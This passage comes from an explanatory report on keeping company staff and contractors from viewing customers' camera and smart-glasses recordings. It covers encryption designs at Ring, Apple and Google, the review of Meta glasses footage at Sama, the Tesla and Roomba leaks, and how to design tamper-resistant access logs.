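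The court has not examined whether the 1,500 engineers had the access Baig describes. He claims that Meta retaliated against him in violation of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report certain kinds of fraud and breaches of SEC rules. On 23 March 2026 Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the claim but allowed him to try again. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026), she found that he had not adequately alleged the elements of securities or wire fraud, or that he had reported violations of SEC rules on cybersecurity disclosures. Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* adds that she did not consider his reports to be about internal accounting controls.

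Baig has since filed a fourth version of the complaint. Meta has asked for it to be dismissed permanently, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*, arguing that it repeats theories the judge has already rejected and does not show that the managers responsible knew about his reports. No ruling appears to have been published. If the March decision's reasoning stands, an American engineer who warns that too many colleagues can open customers' data may have no protection under this law unless the warning also concerns fraud or a breach of investor disclosure rules.

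## Encrypting recordings so that staff cannot view them

The people who administer a company's access limits can usually grant themselves more access. Encryption can keep them from viewing recordings, but only if nobody at the company can get the key. Otherwise, staff can still watch video that the company truthfully advertises as "encrypted".

### Who holds the key

Encryption scrambles a file, such as a camera's video of a woman in her kitchen, so that only someone with the key can read it. The key is in effect a very long password.

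With *encryption in transit*, the camera and the company's server agree on a temporary key. The camera scrambles the video with this key, and the server unscrambles it on arrival. A neighbour who intercepts the Wi-Fi signal can't watch the video, but anyone who gets into the server can.

*Encryption at rest* means the server scrambles the video again before saving it, and the company holds the key. A thief who steals the disk cannot watch the video. But when a support agent presses play, the company's system checks the agent's permissions and unlocks the video, and an employee with full permissions always passes that check. Ring allegedly lacked encryption at rest in 2017, but having it would probably not have stopped the engineer who watched 81 women that year, because his own login would have unlocked their recordings.

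With end-to-end encryption, the camera scrambles the video before it leaves the house, and the company stores a file it can't read. The customer's phone has the key and unscrambles the video. An employee with full permissions can copy or delete the file but not watch it, which is why the Ring order exempts staff who cannot decrypt recordings.

Someone can test a company's claim that its staff cannot view recordings by asking its support desk to restore the videos of a customer who has lost every phone, backup and recovery code. If the staff can restore them, the company has a key that decrypts them.

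End-to-end encryption also helps if an employee resets a customer's password and signs in as her. Ring now requires a phone to have the customer's key, as well as the right password, before it can play encrypted video.

### What Ring's customers give up

A server can't search for a parcel in a video it can't decrypt. Cryptographers have ways to compute on encrypted data, but these are far too slow for AI. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that such methods can manage simple tasks, such as producing a digital signature, but that running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation. They work for NCC Group, a security firm that Google hired to examine one of its systems.

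Ring has offered end-to-end encryption since 2021, but it is off by default. The first version disabled many features, which Ring lists in *Using legacy video end-to-end encryption (E2EE)*. Ring has since replaced that version with one that disables fewer.

| Feature | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Searching videos by description | Lost | Lost |
| Written descriptions of clips | Lost | Lost |
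| Alerts that recognise a person | Lost | Lost if Ring's servers do the analysis |
| Access for other people, such as family members | Lost | Lost |
| Round-the-clock recording | Lost | Works |
| Live view | One phone at a time | Works |
| Sharing a video | No links | Works, according to Amazon |

The current version also rules out any other feature that needs Ring's servers to process readable video. Some older cameras can't use it because they can't encrypt video themselves. Customers can turn it on for individual cameras, so a family could protect video from the nursery camera and keep AI alerts on the front-door camera. Recordings made before a customer turns it on keep their weaker protection.

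The loss of video search follows directly from end-to-end encryption, but the reason family members lose access is less clear. In TAKE, the system Ring is introducing as its new default, each person with shared access keeps keys on their own devices, so Ring does not seem to need its own key for sharing to work. Amazon says only that end-to-end encryption limits access "by design", so family members' loss of access may be a product decision.

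### Analysing video at home

One way to keep AI features is to run them on a device the customer owns. Apple does this with HomeKit Secure Video, a service for cameras from various manufacturers. According to Apple's *HomeKit camera security*, the camera sends its video over the home network to a *home hub*, an Apple device that stays in the house. The hub decrypts the video and looks for significant events. If it finds one, it encrypts the clip with a new key and uploads it to Apple's servers. It also uploads that key and details such as who appears in the clip, both with end-to-end encryption, so Apple's staff can't read them.

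HomeKit users get alerts about people, pets and cars without giving Apple video it can view. The first version of Ring's encryption disabled person detection because Ring ran that detection on its own servers.

Customers who use Apple's approach need a hub and a paid iCloud+ plan, and MacRumors' *iOS 27 Home App* reported that the 50GB plan supports only one camera. They can view only the last ten days of activity, according to Apple's *Store encrypted security camera footage in iCloud with HomeKit Secure Video*, while Ring keeps clips for up to 180 days.

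A home hub also has less computing power than a data centre. iOS 27 added written descriptions of clips and the ability to search them in ordinary language, and Cult of Mac reported that these features run partly on the customer's devices and partly on Apple's servers. iDrop News' *Apple Intelligence Wakes HomeKit Secure Video from Its Timeline Nightmare* confirmed that Apple still stores the recordings with end-to-end encryption. But for some requests, a server outside the home now has to process readable information about the recordings.

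### Servers that administrators cannot inspect

Apple uses its Private Cloud Compute servers for this, and built them so that its own administrators could not see what customers send. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company did not rely on ordinary permissions because administrators generally need powerful emergency access during an outage, and it is very hard to limit what they do while using it. Apple therefore left out the tools that would let them log in remotely or examine a running program. Even error reports can contain only information that Apple specified in advance.

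A customer's phone still needs evidence that it has reached one of these servers and not an altered copy. The server provides this through *attestation*, a signed statement of exactly which software it is running. It works like this:

1. Apple inspects each server and certifies a key locked inside its security chip.
2. Apple computes a fingerprint of each software release, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, and adds it to a public log. Nobody can remove an entry without detection.
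3. The server sends the phone the fingerprint of the software it is running, with a signature that only a genuine server can produce.
4. The phone looks for that fingerprint in the log. If it finds a match, it encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can open it.
5. The server decrypts the request, answers it and deletes the data.

The last step depends on the software because, as *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) points out, no encryption method can make a server delete data it has read. Outsiders need to examine the software to see whether it does so. Apple publishes it for this purpose and provides a version that researchers can run on a Mac. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish each release, so a bad release could run for some time before anyone outside the company could study it.

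Google's counterpart is Private AI Compute. Google says in *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) that administrators cannot reach customers' data even in a "break glass" emergency. However, outsiders could verify less of the system at launch. Google published fingerprints of the programs, which show whether a program has changed but not what it does. The phone relied on Google's internal systems to check the servers, and outside experts could not yet inspect the evidence from those checks, though Google planned to allow this later. The system's first uses were features of Pixel phones, not home cameras, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*.

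NCC Group spent 100 person-days on its review for Google. Anderson and colleagues concluded that users would get a high level of protection from malicious insiders, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still decide to extract their data. They considered this unavoidable because whoever builds the hardware can add a way to copy the data it processes. Customers therefore still have to trust the company that runs the server.

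Ring's TAKE seals off less of the process, because its protected store holds the keys but the analysis happens elsewhere. When a customer uses video search, for example, the store releases a key to the search service, which decrypts the video. Ring says the service keeps the key only in memory and discards it afterwards. But the service does not have to run on a sealed server, and Ring says it is still exploring such a requirement. An engineer with enough control over the service might be able to copy video while the service is processing it.

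Ring can also regain access after it deletes its keys at 24 hours. If a customer plays a week-old clip, the app sends Ring the key so that its servers can adjust the video to her connection. Ring cannot request the key, but the customer may not realise that pressing play sends it.

### Flaws that researchers have found

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protected areas in current Intel and AMD chips. The attack, TEE.fail, uses a small device placed between a memory chip and its slot. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes but also requires control of the server's operating system. The researchers could then obtain the keys that sign attestations, so an unprotected server could pass as a sealed one. SC Media reported that Intel and AMD did not plan a fix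 because they do not design these protections to withstand such physical attacks.

This matters for insider misuse because data centre technicians have physical access to the servers. Google uses AMD's protection for some Private AI Compute servers. Apple originally ran Private Cloud Compute only on its own chips, but in 2026 it began extending the system to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel and Nvidia hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the company does not rely on those chips' protections alone. For the most sensitive parts, Apple requires proof from security hardware made by at least two independent companies.

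Both systems also make it hard to target one person. A relay run by another company hides each customer's internet address, and the request carries no account name. A technician who broke into one server might see some strangers' requests but would struggle to find those of a former girlfriend. The protection is incomplete because a request can contain a name or address. NCC Group also found that the timing of requests might identify someone under particular conditions, though it considered this difficult to exploit.

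Software errors are another risk. In August 2026, Cyber Security News reported a flaw in the first program that runs when a Private Cloud Compute server starts. An attacker who already had a privileged position on the network could use the flaw to write files to the server, according to ThreatCluster's *Apple's Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). Apple paid $150,000 to the researcher who found it.

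NCC Group found that developers at Google investigating a crash could see a program's error messages, which might have included customers' data. Google replied that its systems automatically remove such data, but acknowledged that it could not rule out bugs in that process. A company that builds sealed servers should therefore check whether its crash reports contain customers' data, as well as whether administrators can log in.

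Sealed servers do not remove the need for people to label recordings. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) notes that Apple's promise to retain nothing can hold when a server runs a trained model, but probably not when it trains one. A company that wants recordings for training still needs volunteers or customers who opt in.

### Whether encryption should be the default

After the 2023 FTC settlement, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) called on Ring to turn on end-to-end encryption by default. It repeated the demand in a 2026 campaign called Encrypt It Already, arguing that this encryption gives users, rather than companies or governments, control over data. EFF listed Ring among services that already had the feature but left it off by default.

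Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review* found that Ring's set-up process did not mention the difference between its standard encryption and end-to-end encryption. Ring also enrolled new customers in a 30-day trial of its AI features, so cameras began sending video for processing before customers could turn on end-to-end encryption.

Ring does not appear to have published how many customers encrypt their recordings so that staff cannot view them. The number is probably small, as it was for the on-device speech option that Amazon withdrew from its Echo speakers.

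Ring leaves end-to-end encryption optional mainly because turning it on disables some features. This is a fair reason for a doorbell, because many people buy one to learn whether a visitor is a courier or a stranger. It is a weaker reason for a bedroom camera, because fewer people need to search months of bedroom video and a stranger watching it would do more harm.

Companies also worry about customers who lose their keys. A customer who loses every means of recovery can never view her old videos again, and she may blame the company. But this no longer explains Ring's choice of default, because TAKE creates the same risk once Ring deletes its copy of the keys. To reduce this risk, Ring offers several ways to recover keys, including a twelve-word passphrase and backups in the customer's iCloud or Google account. Most of these also work with end-to-end encryption.

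Customer support is an even weaker objection to encryption. A support agent can't view an encrypted clip, but the customer can send a copy, which is how Ring says its support already works. Some faults will take longer to diagnose, particularly if the customer can't open the app.

A camera maker could therefore turn on end-to-end encryption by default for indoor cameras and let customers choose whether to use it at the front door. Ring's settings already work separately for each camera. But Ring would first need to restore access for family members, or many households would turn the encryption off.

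### What encryption leaves exposed

Encrypting a video usually leaves its *metadata*, the information about the recording, readable. Ring stores details such as timestamps alongside the encrypted video. According to the Mozilla review, a BBC data request showed that Ring also recorded when someone rang the doorbell and when the owner spoke to a visitor through the app. An employee who could see a few weeks of such records might work out when a woman usually gets home without watching any video. The company should limit access to metadata as strictly as access to recordings, and delete what it does not need. Apple encrypts the details attached to each HomeKit clip, which shows that a company can hide at least some metadata from its own staff.

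Encryption also does not protect clips that a customer sends to support or donates for research. Staff receive copies they can watch, so the company needs ordinary access permissions and deletion dates for those copies.

Encryption does not protect a customer from someone whose phone already has a key. When a Ring customer first turns on TAKE or end-to-end encryption, the app automatically gives keys to every phone signed in to her account. One possible explanation of the whistleblower's case at Ring is that a former employee had set up the customer's camera and stayed signed in to her account. In that situation, his phone would also receive the keys if she turned on encryption. Ring's app lets customers view and remove the devices that have joined, so the company should prompt customers to check the list when they turn encryption on.

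Employees who can change the software may be able to bypass these protections. Ring's cameras install updates automatically, as the Mozilla reviewer noted, and Ring also writes the app that holds the customer's keys. An engineer who secretly added code to an update could make a camera send a second, readable copy of its video, or make the app send Ring the key. Apple has the same control over its home hubs.

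A company can make this much harder by requiring a second engineer to approve every change and by allowing devices to install only updates that a separate team has signed. It should also send every customer the same update, because a stalker could use a version built for one household to spy on the people there. A public log of releases, like the one Apple keeps for its servers, would let outsiders check that a camera had received the same software as all the others.

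## Supervising reviewers and outside contractors

Annotators need access to the recordings they are paid to label, so neither access restrictions nor encryption can keep those recordings from them. A company can still control which clips each annotator receives, how much the clips reveal about the people in them, and whether the annotator can take a copy away.

### Preparing clips before anyone watches them

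The first safeguard is software that scans for nudity, toilets, bank cards, children and similar content and filters out those clips. Suppose a maker of camera glasses has 100,000 clips to label, and 1,000 of them are intimate. A filter that catches 95% of the intimate clips still lets 50 through. A stricter filter that catches 99% lets only 10 through, but it may also remove 10% of the harmless clips, or 9,900, which most projects can do without.

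Filtering works less well when the company needs the material the filter removes. A model needs pictures of bathrooms to learn to recognise bathrooms, so the company should stage those scenes or pay volunteers for them. The filter should also check audio and transcripts, because a clip that shows only a bedroom ceiling can still include a couple's argument.

The next step is to blur faces in the clips that remain. Blurring software usually has to find the face in every frame, and a ten-second clip at 30 frames a second has 300 frames. If the software finds the face 99% of the time and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one frame shows the face is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. In practice the misses cluster. The software may handle a hundred daylight clips perfectly and then miss a face throughout a clip lit by a bedside lamp, so the average error rate can be low even when the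 software fails completely in the most private settings. The company should therefore test blurring separately on dark footage, and hold back any clip in which the software finds a body but no face.

Blurring also leaves tattoos, voices and family photographs on the wall intact. These details may be enough to identify someone if the reviewer knows where the clip comes from. Before sending a clip, the company should remove the account number, device serial number, location and exact time. It should also divide each home's clips among several reviewers, because someone who labels 200 clips from one home will learn a good deal about the family, even if a code has replaced their name.

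### Controlling the review room

A phone ban keeps reviewers from photographing recordings that the viewing tool does not let them download, provided they work at a supervised site. The tool can also overlay a faint code on the picture to identify the reviewer. The company can then trace a photograph that turns up online, although the code does not stop anyone from taking one.

Reviewers sometimes need a colleague's opinion on a difficult clip, and the office chat is the obvious place to ask. The company should block images in the chat and let reviewers send links that open only in the viewing tool, and only for people with permission to see the clip. Otherwise, copies will collect in a system that nobody thinks of as a store of recordings.

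Some intimate clips will get past the filter, so reviewers need a button to reject them. Pressing it should immediately hide the clip from every other reviewer and alert someone at the device company as well as the contractor, because the device company can find other copies and correct the filter. Rejecting a clip must not count against the reviewer. If she has to label 1,000 clips a shift and rejected clips do not count toward that total, she will probably label a clip of a naked man instead of rejecting it.

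The company can check whether reviewers use the button by adding staged clips made with actors. If reviewers report 30 of 40 staged clips (75%) and 60 real ones in a month, they probably received about 80 real intimate clips that month (60 ÷ 0.75). This assumes that reviewers treat real and staged clips alike, so the staged ones have to be convincing.

The button also protects reviewers. Sama, an outsourcing firm with offices in Nairobi, used to moderate Facebook posts for Meta. Of 144 moderators who had a clinical assessment, 81% had severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*. Those who sought an assessment may have had worse symptoms than their colleagues, and moderators saw far more violence than annotators usually do. Even so, annotators should be able to skip a distressing clip without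 telling a manager why.

### Contracts and audits

When the reviewers work for another firm, the device company has to impose these safeguards by contract. Besides the instructions and audit rights that European law already requires, a useful contract names the sites where review is allowed, bars the contractor from subcontracting without permission, sets a deadline for reporting a leak, and states when the contractor must delete its copies.

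The contract's confidentiality clause should also include an exception for reporting problems. It should bar reviewers from describing customers' recordings to friends or posting them online, but allow them to tell the device company or a regulator that the filter is failing. If the clause forbids all discussion, the company may first learn of problems from the press.

An audit should test the controls at the review site as well as check the paperwork. The auditor can arrive unannounced, sit at a reviewer's desk and try to copy a clip. She can also compare the list of active logins with the people in the building. An annual questionnaire would probably not have revealed the workaround that let Ring's Kyiv staff log in from home.

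### What workers saw through Meta's glasses

Meta sells camera glasses under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands, and it sold more than seven million pairs of the Ray-Ban model in 2025. On 27 February 2026, two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, reported that people at Sama were labelling footage from the glasses. Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See* (2026) names the journalists as Naipanoi Lepapa, Ahmed Abdigadir and Julia Lindblom. They spoke to more than 30 Sama employees, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Several of the employees had labelled images, video or speech from the glasses, while some had worked only on other projects.

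These workers described seeing footage of people using the toilet, undressing and having sex, as well as footage of bank cards and of wearers watching pornography. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses* describes a clip in which a man put the glasses on a bedside table and his wife came in and undressed, apparently unaware that they were recording. Other workers checked transcripts of conversations with Meta's AI assistant, some of which were about crimes and sex. One worker said of the people in the videos, "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording."

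Meta told the BBC that it sometimes uses contractors to review content people share with Meta AI, in order to improve the glasses, and that the data "is first filtered to protect people's privacy", TechRound reported. Meta says other media stays on the user's device. The dispute is therefore about how well the filter works and whether wearers knew what they were sharing.

Workers said that the face-blurring software sometimes failed. A former Meta employee also told the journalists that "the algorithms sometimes miss", especially in difficult light, according to The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards*. The more detailed accounts describe imperfect blurring, although The Next Web states that nobody anonymised the footage before review. Former Meta employees also said that sensitive data was not supposed to be used for training. If so, the filter failed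 at its main task, because blurring a face does little to protect someone a stranger is watching on the toilet. No one has published how often this happened.

Accidental recording probably explains some of the footage that reviewers saw. UploadVR reported that reviewers do not receive ordinary photos and videos from Meta's glasses, but do receive some of the pictures that the assistant takes to answer questions. At first, a wearer had to say "look and tell me" before the assistant took a picture. In late 2024, Meta changed the assistant to take one whenever the question seemed to require it, which made a misheard "Hey Meta" much more likely to produce an unwanted picture. Such accidents explain unexpected photos better than long videos. Some of the videos may have come from Live AI, a mode for continuous conversation that can capture clips.

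Reports conflict on whether wearers agreed to have their footage reviewed. Fortune (2026) attributes the footage to users who opted into sharing data for AI training, while UploadVR says there is no way to opt out of review for Meta AI. The Decoder's account may reconcile the two. It says Meta asks for active consent before storing voice recordings to improve its products, but the assistant automatically processes speech, text and images, and users cannot turn this off. A wearer could therefore decline the training setting and still send pictures to Meta by asking the assistant a question. European retailers gave the journalists inconsistent answers about whether data left the glasses.

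Sama's workplace controls seem to have been strict. Its offices had cameras everywhere, workers could not bring in phones or recording devices, and everyone had signed a confidentiality agreement. The reports do not describe any worker copying or leaking a clip. But reviewers had little power to protect the people they were watching. PetaPixel's *Disturbing Report Says Workers are Watching Private Footage* (2026) noted that some told the newspapers they felt unable to refuse assignments, and that others said anyone who asked questions risked losing the job. According to The Next Web, they also had no way to flag footage they believed was recorded without consent. Meta therefore missed reports from the people best placed to tell it that the filter was missing clips.

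### The end of Sama's contract

Meta ended the contract less than two months after the investigation appeared. On 16 April Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice of redundancy. Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026) attributes the number to Sama.

Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, but would not say which ones or when it had reached that conclusion. Sama replied that it had met the standards for operations, security and quality. "At no point were we notified of any failure to meet those standards," it said in a statement quoted by Madhyamam. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accused Meta of retaliating against workers who had spoken out, and said the standards were "standards of secrecy". Meta has not responded to that accusation.

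The timing suggests that the investigation influenced the decision, but the motive is unclear. Meta might have checked Sama after the report and found real problems, or it might have wanted to drop an embarrassing supplier. If Sama was breaking the rules, Meta has to explain why its own supervision did not catch this earlier. Otherwise, dismissing Sama did not fix the problem with the clips, because Meta chose and filtered what the workers saw. Annotators at other firms have learned that 1,108 people lost their jobs after some of them complained, so they may be slower to report the next problem.

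### Inquiries and lawsuits over the glasses

In early March the UK's Information Commissioner's Office called the Swedish report "concerning" and asked Meta how it processes, stores and reviews data from the glasses. Kenya's data protection commissioner announced an investigation into whether the glasses comply with Kenyan law. Neither regulator appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026.

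Sending European customers' footage to Nairobi also raises questions under EU data protection law. The EU has not issued an adequacy decision for Kenya, which would recognise that Kenyan law protects personal data about as well as the GDPR does. Companies can still send data there if they use other safeguards, usually contract terms. Petra Wierup, a lawyer at Sweden's data protection authority, told the newspapers that if Meta is the controller, its subcontractors abroad must give the data the same protection.

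In March, US customers filed a proposed class action in federal court in California, alleging that Meta advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending footage to contractors. On 31 August they amended the complaint to add people who never owned the glasses but appeared in someone else's recordings. Hong (2026), in *‘Feeding the beast’*, quotes their argument that a bystander who agrees to a friend's recording has not agreed to let people overseas inspect it. Meta told Hong that it disagrees with the allegations and will fight them.

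By October the case had been consolidated and the bystander class was still only proposed, according to Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*. In September, The News International's *Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns* (2026) reported that more than 70 people had also sued over intimate images that they say the company exposed to workers. No court appears to have ruled on the facts.

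These plaintiffs may struggle to show that their own clips were seen by a worker, since only Meta and its contractor would have records of who opened which clips. The original complaint relies on the Swedish report for its account of the review in Kenya.

US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey took up the matter in October in a letter to Meta. They wrote that human review for a service the person in the picture had knowingly requested is one thing, but showing unsuspecting people's intimate moments to strangers to train AI is "quite another" (Cole, 2026, *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation*). They asked what imagery Meta uses for training and whether people can have their data deleted. Meta had until 25 November to reply (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*), and does not appear to have published a response.

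Meta has made other changes since the investigation. *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (Yildirim, 2026) lists a ban on Instagram videos that show wearers harassing people, an update that stops recording if the wearer covers the warning light, and a model without a camera. The first two protect strangers from wearers. None of the three limits what a reviewer sees after a wearer asks the assistant a question.

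### Clips in Tesla's office chats

Tesla trains its driving software on footage from cameras on all sides of its cars. *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars* (Stecklow, Cunningham and Jin, Reuters, 2023) reported that employees shared some of this footage for amusement between 2019 and 2022. Nine former employees described the sharing, which took place on Tesla's internal messaging system.

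The clips included a naked man approaching a car, and a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle. The crash video spread around an office in San Mateo, California, through private chats. Employees also added joke captions to pictures of dogs and odd road signs. Former employees said managers sometimes objected to clips in the larger group chats, but people kept sharing them privately.

Tesla assured customers in its privacy notice that camera recordings "remain anonymous and are not linked to you or your vehicle". But seven former employees told Reuters that the program they used at work could show where a car had made a recording. If a clip was filmed in a garage, the location could reveal where the owner lived.

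The evidence is weaker than in a case with documents. Reuters contacted more than 300 former employees, and only about a dozen answered questions, all anonymously. Reuters obtained none of the shared clips and could not establish how common the practice was or whether it had continued. Some interviewees said they had seen colleagues share footage only for legitimate reasons, such as asking for help with a label. Both accounts are plausible because employees used the same chat for both purposes.

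Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to its chief executive, Elon Musk, later that month to ask about the sharing and Tesla's safeguards. The company does not appear to have published an answer. Henry Yeh, a Tesla owner in San Francisco, filed a proposed class action the day after the report. The suit does not appear to have led to a public ruling on whether employees did what they described.

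### Roomba pictures on Facebook

In December 2022 Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that pictures taken by robot vacuum cleaners had ended up in private groups on Facebook and other sites. She obtained 15 of the pictures, including one of a woman sitting on a toilet. The robots were test versions of iRobot's Roomba and had recorded the pictures in 2020. iRobot sent footage to Scale AI, a labelling company, whose gig workers drew boxes around furniture and other objects. Workers in Venezuela posted the pictures in groups where they discussed their work.

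iRobot confirmed that its robots had taken the pictures. It said that they were development models that it never sold to customers, that the people using them were employees or paid volunteers who had signed agreements, and that each robot carried a green sticker warning of video recording. It also said it was ending its relationship with the provider responsible for the leak.

iRobot's paid volunteers had less protection than the term suggests. Several later told Guo that they felt misled, because they had not understood that people outside the company would look at the pictures. Their agreements could not stop a worker with a home computer from copying an image, and neither could the confidentiality terms that the worker had accepted.

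### Where the safeguards failed

The three cases involve similar work but different failures.

| Case | Who reviewed the recordings | Main failure | What would have helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta glasses | Contractor's staff at a guarded site | Intimate clips passed the filter, and workers had no safe way to reject them | A stricter filter and a reject button that alerts Meta |
| Tesla | Its own employees | Staff could copy clips into chats and see where cars had recorded them | A viewing tool that blocks copying and hides locations |
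| Roomba test robots | Gig workers hired through a labelling company | Workers could copy pictures and post them online | Review only at supervised sites |

A phone ban would have done little at Tesla, where employees shared clips through the company's own software. Sama had a phone ban, and its reviewers still saw material they should not have seen. Better filtering would have helped in all three cases, because reviewers cannot post a picture in a chat or on Facebook if they never receive it. But a filter cannot remove everything people might share. Tesla's employees also shared funny pictures of dogs, which nobody would classify as sensitive.

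The volunteers at iRobot had signed agreements, so better consent would not have prevented the leak there. It would have helped some of Meta's customers, who might have left the glasses in another room if they had known a person could see the pictures.

### Whether in-house review is safer

After a leak or an embarrassing report, a company may promise that only its own employees will review recordings, as Apple did for Siri in 2019. Employees are easier to train and supervise, and they have more to lose than someone paid a few cents a task. The company also makes fewer copies of the recordings when it does not send them to another firm.

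A company's own employees can also misuse recordings. Tesla had once used Sama, then called Samasource, for labelling, but by 2019 was no longer satisfied with the work, according to Reuters. The sharing of recordings that former employees described took place among Tesla's own staff. Ring's worst known case also involved an employee. Employees often have access to other systems, such as customer accounts or a staff directory, which can help them match an anonymous clip to a name and address more easily than a contractor who receives only the clip.

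When review is outsourced, the contractor may hide mistakes to keep the contract, and its workers may not know who at the device company to report problems to. Each further subcontractor makes it harder to establish who has a copy of the recordings. iRobot sent its pictures to Scale AI, which passed them to people working from home in another country. Neither company could see what those workers did with the pictures.

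Three cases cannot show which arrangement is safer on average, especially since they became public because something went wrong. They suggest that the conditions reviewers work under matter more than who employs them. A contractor's guarded office with a good filter is probably safer than an in-house team with an open chat and a location display. Home-based gig work is the hardest arrangement to justify for footage from inside people's houses, because the company cannot keep phones out of the room where the reviewer works.

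A company that uses both employees and contractors as reviewers can divide the clips by how much harm a leak would do. Contractors at an audited site could label street scenes and kitchen appliances. Clips that the filter marks as doubtful could go to a few employees who have no access to customer accounts and may reject anything they think should not be there. These employees would see more intimate material than anyone else, so the company should keep the group small, rotate people out of it, and delete most of the doubtful clips without anyone watching them.

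## Logging access and detecting misuse

Even with access limits, some support agents, annotators and engineers can still open recordings, so a company also needs to log access and have someone read the log. Makers of cameras and speakers have published little about how they do this, so the best evidence comes from other organisations that hold private information about many people, including a card company, a tax office, a ride-hailing company and two social networks.

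### What each log entry should contain

A useful entry has at least five parts.

| Part | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Agent 4127, using her own login | Who opened the recording |
| Recording | Clip 2041, camera 2, account 731906 | Whose home it shows |
| Time | 14:02:10 to 14:03:55 | Whether she was on shift, and how long she watched |
| Action | Played twice, then tried to download | Whether she took a copy |
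| Stated reason | Ticket 55310, missed visitor alerts | Whether the access fits her work |

The log should include failed attempts. If an agent tries to open 30 accounts and is denied access to all of them, the company should find out why she tried, even though she saw no recordings.

Some logs leave out which customer's record someone opened. *Report of investigation into AMEX*, which Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, published in June 2026, describes the consequences at American Express. A customer complained that an employee with whom they had been in a relationship had looked through their account. The customer realised this when the employee mentioned details from the account in conversation. American Express accepted that the employee had opened the records but could not establish how often.

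American Express had three kinds of log. One recorded when an employee opened or closed a program, and another recorded changes to a customer's record. Only the third, *account-level access logging*, recorded each time an employee opened a particular customer's record, and the company had not turned it on in every system that held this customer's data. In a system without it, an employee could read a record without changing it, and the logs would not show whose record it was. The same gap would be worse at a camera company, because an employee can spy on customers by watching their recordings without changing anything.

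American Express called the access an isolated incident. The regulator replied that the company could not know this for systems that did not log access to each customer record. It ordered American Express to add account-level logging within six months, and did not consider this an unreasonable burden for a company of its size.

Both the system that releases a file and the program in which staff watch it should log each access. Police in London are investigating a former Meta employee who allegedly wrote a script to get around internal checks and download about 30,000 private Facebook images, Information Age reported. Someone who uses a script may never open the viewing program, so a log kept only by that program would miss the downloads. Meta says it discovered the breach itself, dismissed the employee and referred the case to law enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026).

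The company should log access to transcripts and written descriptions as it does for video, along with the questions staff ask any AI assistant that searches them. It should also record each time someone adds a user to a customer's account. A technician at ADT, a home security company, watched customers' cameras after adding his own email address to their accounts. A log of staff logins would not have shown this.

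The stated reason for access is the hardest part to get right. If staff can type anything, many will type "support", so it is better to require a ticket number that software can check. Staff may also disagree in good faith about what counts as a valid reason. Human Resources Director's *25-year IRD veteran loses dismissal challenge over 109-second account access* (2026) describes a customer service officer at Inland Revenue, New Zealand's tax office, who opened the account of a man she had never spoken to. She said she wanted to be able to recognise him if he called, which she considered a valid business reason. Her acting team leader had told staff not to open the account. Inland Revenue dismissed her, and the Employment Relations Authority upheld the decision in November 2026. A short menu of approved reasons, each requiring a ticket, would leave less room for disagreement.

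Companies should keep these logs for several years. The whistleblower's report at Ring arrived almost two and a half years after the alleged conduct began, so a log that Ring deleted after 12 months would have been little help. Storing the logs costs little. A company whose staff open 20,000 clips a day would produce about 22 million entries in three years, which would take up about 11 gigabytes at 500 bytes each.

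### Keeping staff from changing the log

An engineer who can edit the log can watch a clip and then delete the entry. Storage administrators are the most likely to be able to do this, because they often run the logging as well. The company should send each entry straight to a separate system that accepts new entries but does not allow existing ones to be changed or deleted. That system's administrators should not be able to open recordings. The NIST catalogue covers this under AU-9, protection of audit information.

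The company can also make tampering easy to detect by linking the entries. The system computes a fingerprint for each entry from its contents and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *H* is the function that produces the fingerprint. If someone deletes entry 500, the fingerprint of entry 501 no longer matches what comes before it. An engineer with complete control of the log could recompute every later fingerprint to hide the change. To prevent this, the company can send the latest fingerprint to its outside auditor every day. Any change to an earlier entry then produces a mismatch with the auditor's copy.

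These measures don't help if an engineer stops the system from creating log entries. A simple check is to compare the number of files the storage system released each day with the number of log entries. If it released 20,000 files and the log has 19,940 entries, someone needs to account for the other 60.

The log itself is sensitive, since it may reveal that a customer asked for help after a burglary or that the police wanted her video. The company should limit who can search the log, and it should record those searches too.

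### How monitoring lapsed at Uber

A complete, tamper-proof log still detects nothing until someone looks at it. Uber's experience shows how quickly a company can stop looking.

In November 2014 the press reported that Uber had an internal tool called "God View", which displayed riders' personal information. Uber responded publicly that data security specialists were closely monitoring access to riders' and drivers' accounts "on an ongoing basis". The FTC alleges in its complaint, *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc*, that this was not always true.

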